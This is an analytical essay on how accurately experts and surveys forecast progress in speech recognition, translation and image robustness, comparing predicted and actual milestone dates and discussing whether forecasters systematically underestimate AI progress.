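OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech and the version that beat human listeners in noise on about 5 million. Both totals fall inside the two ranges that Moore extrapolated from 140 hours. Google used 12 million hours of unlabelled recordings for its Universal Speech Model in 2023.

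Some of that agreement is luck. The 680,000 hours cover nearly a hundred languages, and only about 440,000 of them pair English speech with English transcripts. Moore's trend line described one recogniser on one kind of broadcast, while Whisper has to handle almost any audio people put online. Whisper's error rate also hasn't fallen close to zero.

Moore was right that a better method would change the slope. IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of about 16 percent on a test of telephone calls. In 2017, with slightly less training speech, the company's neural networks reached 5.5 percent on Switchboard, though they did worse on CallHome. The 2004 and 2017 tests used different calls, so the comparison is rough. But with the slope from the broadcast experiment, cutting the error rate from 16 to 5.5 percent would have taken more than 200 times as much training speech. The companies came close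 to human transcribers on Switchboard with about 2,000 hours of it.

Methods have kept improving since Whisper. In 2024 NVIDIA released Canary, which did better than Whisper on standard tests in four languages after training on about 85,000 hours of speech. A ten-year-old has heard less than an eighth of that, so Moore was also right that machines learn from speech much less efficiently than children do.

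Moore wrongly treated millions of hours of speech as out of reach. In 2003 people had to record and transcribe most training speech specifically for that use, and collecting 2,000 hours was a large project. Moore didn't foresee that the public would upload enormous amounts of captioned video, or that one recogniser could produce usable transcripts for training the next. Better methods also made the extra data more useful, because large neural networks could learn from far more speech than the older models could.

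### Researchers and writers who expected a plateau

Moore's calculation became part of a wider argument that speech recognition had reached its limits. Moore's timeline records a consensus at a 2003 conference in Geneva that existing approaches were making less and less progress and speech companies were running out of money. In *Reaching over the gap*, Scharenborg (2007) cited Moore's work and wrote that more training data was not expected to bring results even close to human performance. Scharenborg hoped that studying how people recognise speech would suggest better models, and accepted that changing approach might make results worse at first.

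This was a reasonable position given the evidence in 2007. The largest training sets had grown to a couple of thousand hours, but error rates on conversation were still far above those of people. Researchers had been trying neural networks on speech since the 1980s without replacing the standard method. Scharenborg's forecast may even have been correct about the models of the time, since nobody ever trained one on a million hours. But it was wrong about where the new approach would come from, because neural networks owed little to the detailed research on human listeners that Scharenborg wanted engineers to use.

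Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (May 2010) was more sweeping. Fortner declared that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 percent, that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that the approach of the past two decades had hit a dead end. He argued that machines would need something like human intelligence before they could recognise speech, so speech recognition could not be a step towards artificial intelligence. The economics blog Econlib (2010) endorsed the argument and linked it to Kurzweil's excessive optimism.

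Fortner could have known that the flat line was wrong. In 2005, the EARS researchers had reported cutting the error rate on a fixed set of conversations from 27.8 to 13.5 percent between 2002 and 2004. Progress had slowed since then, but it had not stopped in 2001. Fortner also presented the end of DARPA's funding as evidence that the research had failed, although the programme was ahead of its targets when the agency stopped funding it.

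It would have been much harder to predict what came next. In December 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton had presented deep neural networks that set a record at identifying speech sounds, but only at a workshop and on a small test. In August 2011, 15 months after Fortner's essay, Microsoft researchers reported that deep networks made a third fewer errors than the traditional approach on Switchboard. In the essay, Fortner had written that none of Microsoft's speech projects aspired to human-level recognition, but Microsoft claimed to have achieved it six years later.

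Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a speech company, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without a well-defined task, and that recognisers already scored above 90 percent in narrow uses such as telephone enquiries. He compared Fortner's argument to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. He said that funding had moved to other projects after the attacks of September 2001, and that thousands of researchers were still at work.

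Pieraccini ended by hoping that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a smarter recipe. This came true almost literally, since Mohamed and Dahl were graduate students in Toronto. His reply described the field better than Fortner's essay did, but it was hardly a forecast, because he gave no date and no reason to expect the discovery soon.

### A specialist's forecasts for 2030

By 2021, forecasters faced the opposite situation, because machines had already matched people on the standard tests. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) made predictions with a 2030 deadline. Hannun was first author on Deep Speech, an influential neural recogniser built at the Chinese company Baidu. Four years remain, but some of the predictions are already doing better than others.

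Hannun expected researchers to keep training speech recognisers on recordings without human transcripts, either by having a model predict missing parts of a recording or by training it on another model's transcripts. This forecast has held up well. Google trained on 12 million hours of unlabelled speech, and the newest Whisper was trained partly on about 4 million hours of speech transcribed by machine.

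Hannun's prediction about voice assistants has fared worst. He thought they would improve "incrementally, not fundamentally", because understanding language and keeping up a conversation were much harder than recognising words. He was right about what was holding assistants back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months later. People can now hold long spoken conversations with assistants about almost any subject, which is more than an incremental improvement. Like the speech researchers of 2003, Hannun knew the field's existing methods well but underestimated how soon a different one would arrive.

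Hannun also predicted that speech recognisers would pass other programs a graph of possible transcripts instead of a single one, so that those programs could use context to choose between "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach". Some language models now go further and process the audio directly. He was right that a single transcript loses useful information, but so far he has been wrong about what would replace it.

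Whether several predictions came true depends on how one counts. Hannun predicted that by 2030 machines would do 99 percent of transcription services' work, with people checking quality and handling difficult recordings. This may already be true of the hours of speech transcribed, because video sites and meeting software caption far more than people could type, but it may not be true of the money spent. He also expected most speech recognition to take place on people's own devices. Phones can now transcribe dictation without an internet connection, but the most capable assistants still rely on data centres.

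Hannun also thought that researchers would stop publishing small improvements in word error rate by 2030, "possibly much sooner". They were still publishing them in 2026, though often on new tests of noisy speech, accents and neglected languages. He predicted that people would not be wearing voice-controlled augmented reality glasses by 2030. Such glasses are on sale, so the outcome will depend on how many people wear them.

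### Which forecasts came closest

Several of these forecasts have a close counterpart in the ASRU surveys:

| Milestone | ASRU median | Rival forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones | 2030 (2003 survey) | 2009 (Kurzweil) | Lenient 2014, strict open |
| Transcription as accurate as a person's | 2030 (2015 survey) | By 2019 (Huang) | Lenient 2016, strict open |
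| Voice translation as good as a human's | 2050 (2015 survey) | 2020 (Huang) | Open |
| Most text created by speech | 2100 (2003 survey) | 2009 (Kurzweil) | Not met |
| Most routine business with an animated face | 2043 (2003 survey) | 2009 (Kurzweil) | Not met |
| Most searches by speech | 2025 (2009 survey, phones only) | 2013 (Gates) | Not met |

Inventors and companies predicted more accurately than surveys when someone would first demonstrate an ability. Kurzweil's forecast for translating telephones was five years too early on a lenient reading, while the survey median was 16 years too late. IBM's forecast of real-time speech translation by 2012 was closer than either. Huang was also much closer than the survey on transcription, if success on Switchboard counts.

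The surveys did better on reliable performance and on common use. Many speech researchers had doubted that people would want to create text by speech, while Kurzweil and Gates tended to assume that people would adopt a technology soon after it worked. The survey was also too optimistic about searching by speech, but less so than Gates.

This comparison favours the individuals, because people remember their most striking forecasts and can pick out the successful ones afterwards. A survey median has no such advantage, and some respondents may have given dates as good as Kurzweil's. The fairest comparison uses his predictions for 2009, since Moore put them to the 2003 respondents before anyone knew the outcome. Of the three in the table, Kurzweil was closer on translating telephones, if that prediction is read leniently, and the survey was closer on the other two.

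Trend lines worked best over a year or two, while researchers were still improving the same kind of system. The EARS researchers did better than their trend line throughout the programme. Over longer periods, trend lines could not show when a new method would change the slope, and Moore's had no dates. But Moore's line predicted surprisingly well how much speech data developers would eventually use, which neither the surveys nor the companies had tried to predict.

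## Did forecasters systematically underestimate progress?

Forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress but not others. In surveys, researchers mostly predicted dates that were too late for the first successes on standard tests, but nearly everyone expected people to adopt the technology sooner than they did. No forecast of when systems would work reliably in ordinary conditions has yet proved too late, though several with distant dates still could.

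### Signed errors

The table gives forecast errors in years, with a plus if the milestone came sooner than forecast and a minus if it came later. "Or worse" marks a milestone that had still not been reached at the end of 2026, so the error grows every year. The table omits research programmes' targets, undated forecasts, the xkcd joke, and milestones whose wording leaves the outcome unclear.

| Kind | Milestone | Forecaster | Date | Lenient | Strict |
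|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Transcribe like the average transcriber | ASRU 1997 | 2020 | +4 | −6 or worse |
| Capability | The same | ASRU 2003 | 2030 | +14 | Not due |
| Capability | The same | ASRU 2009 | 2035 | +19 | Not due |
| Capability | The same | ASRU 2015 | 2030 | +14 | Not due |
| Capability | Recognise speech as well as people | Huang 2016 | 2019 | +3 | −7 or worse |
| Capability | Translating telephones | Kurzweil 1999 | 2009 | −5 | −17 or worse |
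| Capability | The same | ASRU 2003 | 2030 | +16 | Not due |
| Capability | The same | IBM 2007 | 2012 | −2 | −14 or worse |
| Capability | The same | ASRU 2009 | 2040 | +26 | Not due |
| Capability | Translate a voice as well as a person | Huang 2015 | 2020 | −6 or worse | −6 or worse |
| Capability | Ten-minute call with an undetected machine | ASRU 1997, 2003, 2009 | 2050 | +24 or more, if met | Not due |
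| Capability | Find objects without learning from labels first | Efros 2014 | 2015 | −4 | −4 |
| Capability | Read scans better than radiologists | Hinton 2016 | 2021 | Minus, size unknown | −5 or worse |
| Capability | Eight speech, translation and image tasks | 2016 survey | 2023–2033 | +1 to +8 for seven, one not due | −1 for one, five overdue, two not due |
| Adoption | Dictation on most new PCs | ASRU 1997 | 2000 | −7 | −20 |
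| Adoption | Most automated phone lines accept speech | ASRU 1997 | 2002 | Unknown | −19 |
| Adoption | Voice recognition common at home | ASRU 1997 | 2007 | −8 | −15 |
| Adoption | Airline booking by voice the norm | ASRU 1997 | 2007 | −19 or worse | −19 or worse |
| Adoption | Speech a standard part of PCs | Gates 1997 | 2007 | 0 | −19 or worse |
| Adoption | Speech in every device | Gates 2004 | 2014 | 0 | −12 or worse |
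| Adoption | Most text created by speech | Kurzweil 1999 | 2009 | −17 or worse | −17 or worse |
| Adoption | Most routine business with an animated face | Kurzweil 1999 | 2009 | −17 or worse | −17 or worse |
| Adoption | Deaf people read speech on their lenses | Kurzweil 1999 | 2019 | −6 | −7 or worse |
| Adoption | Most searches by speech | Gates 2008 | 2013 | −13 or worse | −13 or worse |
| Adoption | Most phone searches by speech | ASRU 2009 | 2025 | −1 or worse | −1 or worse |

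The strict column can show that a milestone arrived early only once machines have fully met it, so its lack of plus signs is weak evidence that forecasters were too optimistic. The strict errors for dictation, phone lines and the home use dates (2020, 2021 and 2022) based on the opinions of the 21 ASRU respondents in 2021, not on sales figures.

Measuring errors in years also leaves out how far ahead a forecaster was looking. The 1997 respondents expected dictation on most new PCs in three years, and it took at least ten. They expected human-level transcription in 23 years, and on the lenient reading it took 19, a much smaller error relative to the length of the forecast.

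*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. The 1997 transcription forecast would pass on the lenient reading, because the rule allows it an error of almost seven years either way. The dictation forecast, which is allowed less than one year either way, would fail on both readings.

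### Transcription with different arrival dates

The median forecasts for transcription in the first four ASRU surveys were 2020, 2030, 2035 and 2030. If Microsoft's 2016 result counts as reaching the milestone, these dates were 4, 14, 19 and 14 years too late, an average of almost 13 years. By that measure, speech researchers look far too cautious, and more so in 2009 than in 1997.

If machines instead met the milestone in late 2023, when Whisper could match native listeners in noise, the errors are −3, +7, +12 and +7. On the strict reading, machines have still not met it. The earliest possible date is now 2027, which would make the errors −7, +3, +8 and +3, and each further year would lower all four by one. The four medians average about 2029, so if machines fully match transcribers that year, the respondents will have shown almost no bias overall.

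The 1997 forecasts of adoption were too early whichever dates are used. The same 81 people, answering the same questionnaire, expected dictation software and voice control at home at least seven years too soon, and 15 to 20 years too soon according to the 2021 respondents.

### Did forecasters project the recent pace?

Forecasters may assume progress will continue at its recent pace. If so, their errors should be largest just before the pace changes. They would predict milestones too late before progress speeds up and too early before it slows down.

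Some of the speech forecasts followed the pace of recent progress. Forecasts made in 2009 gave the latest median date for transcription, after years of slow progress and two years before deep networks broke through on Switchboard. The 1997 respondents had just seen dictation software go on sale, and they expected it to spread almost at once. Brundage made a similar mistake after progress sped up. In January 2017 he called progress in speech recognition "very fast" and gave a 60 percent chance that machines would beat human results on most of the recognised benchmarks, perhaps seven in ten, by the end of that year.

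But by 2015, speech recognition had been improving quickly for several years, and the median forecast for transcription was still 14 years later than the lenient date. The dates in Moore and Marxer for the end of the old methods also fit this explanation poorly. Between 2003 and 2009, the median date for most recognisers to abandon hidden Markov models moved from 2040 to 2033, and the date for n-grams moved from 2100 to 2045. Over the same period, the date for human-level transcription moved from 2030 to 2035. Researchers had therefore begun to expect new methods sooner without expecting them to bring human accuracy any sooner.

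In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. They argue that people predict grind fairly well because they have experience of similar work, but have little to go on when progress depends on an insight. That would explain why trend lines worked best over a year or two and could not predict when neural networks would arrive.

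Energy costs provide a cleaner test, because some of the forecasts come from formulas. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Experts made some of the forecasts, and the researchers generated the others with models that extend past cost reductions. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The models could only continue the past trend, so they could not predict an acceleration. The experts could have predicted one, but their middle estimates were usually even further off.

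### Did they overrate adoption?

Another possibility is that forecasters overestimate how quickly people will adopt a technology and underestimate how quickly it will improve. Capability milestones should then arrive earlier than forecast and adoption milestones later, whatever the year. The 1997 survey fits this pattern well on the lenient reading, and none of the adoption milestones in the table came early.

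Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found a similar weakness in large German and Austrian expert surveys. Respondents who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic, and those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate the problems of implementing and spreading a technology. Gates, who was selling speech software, fits that description. However, Moore and Marxer report that among speech researchers in 2009, optimism did not correlate with years spent in the field.

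Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, and later panels have checked the results. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a 1977 forecast that programmers would have practical voice input by 1996. A later panel judged that the forecast had not come true because few people needed voice input. Rival technologies were a more common obstacle in computing and communications than in other fields, as when websites removed the need to book flights by voice. But technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall, so misjudged demand can't explain most of the delays.

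Forecasters also did not always underrate capability. Even on the lenient reading, only one of the table's six capability forecasts by individuals and companies, Huang's on speech recognition, was met early. In *Speech-Related Technologies*, Bernsen (2000) deliberately forecast when systems would be ready to deploy, not when people would be using them, but he still expected useful transcription of meetings with several speakers by 2006. The CHiME-6 results of 2020 show that this was much too early for distant microphones and overlapping voices.

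How far ahead a forecast reaches may matter as much as its subject. All the ASRU medians with positive errors were for dates at least 15 years ahead, while most of the adoption forecasts were for ten years ahead or less. People may expect too much progress in the next decade and too little in the one after it. The 2016 survey is evidence against this, because seven of its eight medians were only 7 to 12 years away, and all seven of those milestones still came early on the lenient reading.

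### Did the standards change?

People may also raise their standards for a milestone as machines get closer to it. If so, we would expect forecasters to keep predicting future dates even after machines appear to have reached the milestone, but only if its definition is open to interpretation.

Three forecasts fit a pattern of underestimating progress. The median forecast for transcription was 2030 both before and after Microsoft claimed human parity. The 2015 respondents put translating telephones 20 years away, although Skype already translated calls. The 2021 respondents even dated dictation on new PCs 13 years after Windows first included it.

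Raising the standard can be fair. Often people kept the same milestone but had learned how little of it the first test covered, as they did from the re-tests of Microsoft's translations.

Changing standards can't explain every error. A rising standard should have pushed back the median date for a ten-minute call with an undetected machine, but the date moved 20 years earlier. The 2003 respondents also seem to have dated the move away from hidden Markov models about 15 years too late, and whether a recogniser uses one is a technical fact that doesn't depend on changing standards. Booking flights by voice didn't become the norm by any standard.

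Tests also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that new benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and many observations came from a few sources. Anyone calculating a signed error from such a record may be comparing a forecast about one test with a result on another.

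### The case for a general bias

The best evidence of underestimation comes from the 2016 survey, in which at least seven of the eight milestones were reached before their median forecast dates on the lenient reading. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the milestones independent, there would have been only about a 3.5 percent chance of seven or more being reached early.

The longer record also suggests that forecasters underestimated progress. Every ASRU capability forecast in the table that has come true on a lenient reading gave too late a date, some by decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", citing later forecasts of language and mathematics benchmarks as well.

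The use of medians may partly explain why forecasts were too late. Yokoo points out that a median can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming. In 1997, Japanese experts forecast that the technology to clone livestock from body cells would arrive in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, just after the experts answered. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life science topics to be realized after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the panel judged that 29 of them had already been at least partly realized.

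Signed errors also leave out developments that nobody thought to ask about. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap in studies of forecasting, since failing to foresee a technology can be as harmful as expecting one that never comes. None of the 30 ASRU statements described one model that could transcribe speech, translate it and explain a photograph. Such models now exist, but the signed errors don't include the researchers' failure to anticipate them.

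### Why the case is weak

The plus signs represent only a few separate surprises. Five of them compare forecasts (four ASRU medians and Huang's) with the same Microsoft result. Nearly all the other early arrivals also depended on neural networks, so the 3.5 percent figure, which assumes independence, overstates the evidence. If the networks had reached parity on Switchboard five years later, the 1997 forecast would have been a year too early instead of four years too late. The energy study has the same limitation because it covers one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together, as one of its researchers warns in CMCC's account.

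The choice of arrival date can also create a bias where none exists. Suppose machines pass five reasonable tests of a milestone in 2016, 2019, 2022, 2025 and 2028, and a forecaster predicted the middle date, 2022. The lenient reading uses the first success and makes the forecast six years too late (+6), while the strict reading uses the last and makes it six years too early (−6). On the strict reading of the 2016 survey, at least six of the eight milestones missed their median dates. That would happen by chance about 14 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress.

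People also remember bad forecasts selectively. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on forecasting, recommends reading lists of failed negative predictions. This may be a good way to reduce undue certainty, but such lists include only the pessimists who were wrong. A list of failed optimistic predictions, such as Kurzweil's about animated faces and Hinton's about radiologists, would give the opposite impression.

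It is easier to tell which forecaster was right in hindsight than it was at the time. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where leading computer scientists planned the study of AI, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. They judged that people at the time should have expected the proposal to be much more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be right about far more.

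#### Forecasts that nobody picked for being wrong

Complete sets of forecasts avoid selective memory, and several lean towards optimism. For their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel later judged about 45 percent of them accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes from Kahn and Wiener's wording that they had probably expected 90 to 95 percent to come true.

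Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel. Experts judged each forecast by whether someone had built and tested a working system, because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

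Neither study can reveal underestimation, though, because both count a forecast that a device will exist by 2020 as correct even if the device appears in 1999. The energy study could find errors in both directions because it compared predicted and actual costs. Some of the disagreement about whether forecasters are too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore comes from how researchers test forecasts.

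The experts in the Japanese surveys can also look perceptive or naive, depending on whether partly realized forecasts count as correct. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. Between 64 and 84 percent of the topics had come at least partly true, but only 10 to 28 percent had come fully true. Some were not yet due, since the surveys looked 30 years ahead.

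Older forecasts about speech were also too optimistic. Kuhlen's *An International Delphi Poll on Future Trends in "Information Linguistics"* reports a poll from 1982 and 1983. The 56 specialists who answered the final round expected, on average, that computers would understand speech in research by 2003 and in practical systems by 2006. In 2005, leading recognisers still could not reliably transcribe conversations, let alone understand them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that the most visible early predictions about AI underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be.

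The most direct test for a general bias is still Levermore's review of all 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, which found that about as many had been met by early 2023 as the experts had expected. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and they did so in under seven. The survey's forecast was a 90 percent chance that machines would beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, but they had not done so.

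## What does the record imply for predicting when present brittleness will end?

AI systems are still brittle: many lose much of their accuracy on inputs unlike those their developers prepared them for. The history of speech, translation and image recognition may seem to show that this will end sooner than experts now expect. That inference has three premises:

1. Experts expected brittleness in these tasks to last longer than it did.
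2. Present brittleness is similar in whatever made those forecasts too late.
3. Experts still make the same mistake.

People often leave out the third premise, but the inference fails without it, because forecasters can learn from having been wrong.

### Forecasts of reliability

The record supports the first premise only weakly, because the forecasts that predicted too late a date were mostly about a first success on a standard test, not reliable performance in ordinary conditions. Image recognition models quickly became less brittle on ObjectNet's photographs of objects at odd angles, but nobody seems to have forecast how long that would take, so the ObjectNet result isn't evidence that forecasters were too cautious.

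Since 2021 a few people have forecast reliability directly. The Berkeley researcher Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviews a contest from August 2021 in which forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best scores on four AI tests for each June up to 2025. These were the first results:

| Test | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
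| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to fool the classifier | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the ranges that forecasters had considered 90 percent likely. On MATH, however, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 to 50 percent on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Their longer-range MATH forecast more clearly underestimated progress. They expected 52 percent in June 2025, but the record was already 69.6 percent in June 2023.

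The test on altered pictures was the only one that measured brittleness, and the only one on which progress was slower than forecast. The result fell slightly short of the forecast but was within the range that forecasters had thought plausible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers passed the predicted score in 2023, with 70.69 percent.

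Another forecast of reliability came true early. The research group METR tracks the "80 percent time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an agent completes 80 percent of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Consistent success on software tasks is a kind of reliability, but the time horizon doesn't measure how much performance drops on unfamiliar inputs.

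### Why altered pictures are still a problem

The test of altered pictures shows how brittleness can last even on a simple task. An attacker changes a picture slightly, so that a person would usually still recognise the horse in it but the classifier gives another answer. For a picture x with correct label y, the classifier f passes only if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here δ is the alteration, and the limit means that no colour value can change by more than about 3 percent of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that pass. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, too many for anyone to check every alteration, so researchers run AutoAttack, a set of four programs that search for alterations the classifier gets wrong. A stronger attack could therefore lower a published score.

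*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 percent as the best robust accuracy listed in July 2026. The classifier that reached it dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the list. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a 74 percent classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues first. A different type of network does no better, reaching 74.97 percent in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues.

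Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained classifiers of different sizes on altered pictures and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L measures error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The formula implies that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the researchers used to train their best classifier.

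People also scored only about 90 percent in the team's small test. Some alterations changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so even a classifier that matched human vision exactly would fail about one time in ten. A forecast of when this brittleness will end therefore needs a threshold near 90 percent, or a test that excludes such pictures.

The score's whole gain between June 2022 and July 2026 came by 2024. A straight line from the first score to the last would reach 90 percent in about 2033, but a line through the last two years would never reach it. The slow progress could be due to researchers losing interest as well as to the difficulty of the problem. The most robust classifier gets 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary one, so a developer who doesn't expect attacks has a good reason not to use it.

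### Do these tasks resemble others?

The second premise depends on why the earlier brittleness faded. Speech, translation and image recognition had two advantages: the internet supplied huge numbers of examples, such as captioned videos and photographs, and people could check a system's answers against known ones. Mathematics has the second advantage too, since a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Progress there has also been faster than forecast.

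Plentiful training data and exact scoring don't always end brittleness. Bartoldson and colleagues had both, and trained their best classifier on 300 million artificial pictures, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's original training set. But an opponent chooses the classifier's inputs. A speech recogniser that fails on one speaker in a thousand still works for the other 999, whereas if a classifier fails on one alteration in a billion, an attacker may find that alteration and use it every time. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that large language models, which people can attack with carefully written instructions, may be just as hard to protect.

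Other tasks lack a quick way of checking the answer. Anyone can replay a recording to see whether a transcript is right. But an employer who uses AI to choose between job applicants may wait years to learn whether the person hired was a good choice, and will never learn how the others would have done. Developers therefore can't easily collect millions of corrected examples of such decisions.

The record is a reasonable guide to when systems will stop failing on unusual but natural inputs whose answers people can check, such as a regional accent or a logo with an extra stripe. It is a poor guide to when they will stop failing under attack or on decisions whose results take years to appear.

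### Are forecasters still too cautious?

The best evidence for the third premise comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting other events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI results:

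| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results came from improvements in language models, so the forecasting errors aren't independent.

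The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The earlier study of energy costs found that forecasts were too pessimistic for five of its six technologies. A bias in forecasts of some technologies may therefore not apply to others, even within the same field.

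Todd, who writes about AI and took part in a later forecasting panel, scored forecasts from roughly the last 18 months. They include *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (December 2024) | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
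| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters | People use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
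| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

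Three of these forecasts concern revenue or use, and all three were too low. Earlier forecasters expected people to adopt voice technology much sooner than they did, so adoption forecasts can also err in either direction. None of the six forecasts addresses brittleness, and a system can score 94 percent on mathematics problems and still miscount the stripes on an altered logo.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath and an actual score of 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was first reported as 66.3 percent. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6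 percent. The forecasts were good overall, but the two that clearly missed, for Cybench and OSWorld, were too low.

The bolder forecasters, by contrast, expected too much progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The claim that experts are too cautious is therefore true only of particular groups.

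Forecasters can also correct themselves. After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following June. The MATH result came slightly below the middle of the predicted range and the MMLU result slightly above it. Todd at first assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might not last, and reports forecasting better after dropping that assumption at the end of 2025. Moving every present forecast earlier may therefore correct an error that some forecasters have already corrected.

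### Adjusting a ten-year forecast

Suppose someone still wants to use the past to adjust a present forecast. One way is to divide the actual wait for an earlier milestone by the forecast wait:

r = (actual year − survey year) / (forecast year − survey year)

A ratio below 1 means that the milestone came sooner than forecast. For the 1997 forecast of human-level transcription, the ratio is 19/23, or 0.83, if Microsoft's 2016 result counts. The table also shows the ratios for a stricter judge who chooses 2025, and for 2027, the earliest date still possible on the strict reading:

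| Survey | Forecast wait | Ratio, 2016 | Ratio, 2025 | Ratio, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 years | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| 2003 | 27 years | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 2009 | 26 years | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2015 | 15 years | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

If researchers now expect some failure to end in ten years, the ratios for 2016 and 2025 (0.07 to 1.22) would put the actual wait at about 1 to 12 years. Using the 2027 date raises the upper end to 13 years, and it will keep rising until machines meet the strict standard.

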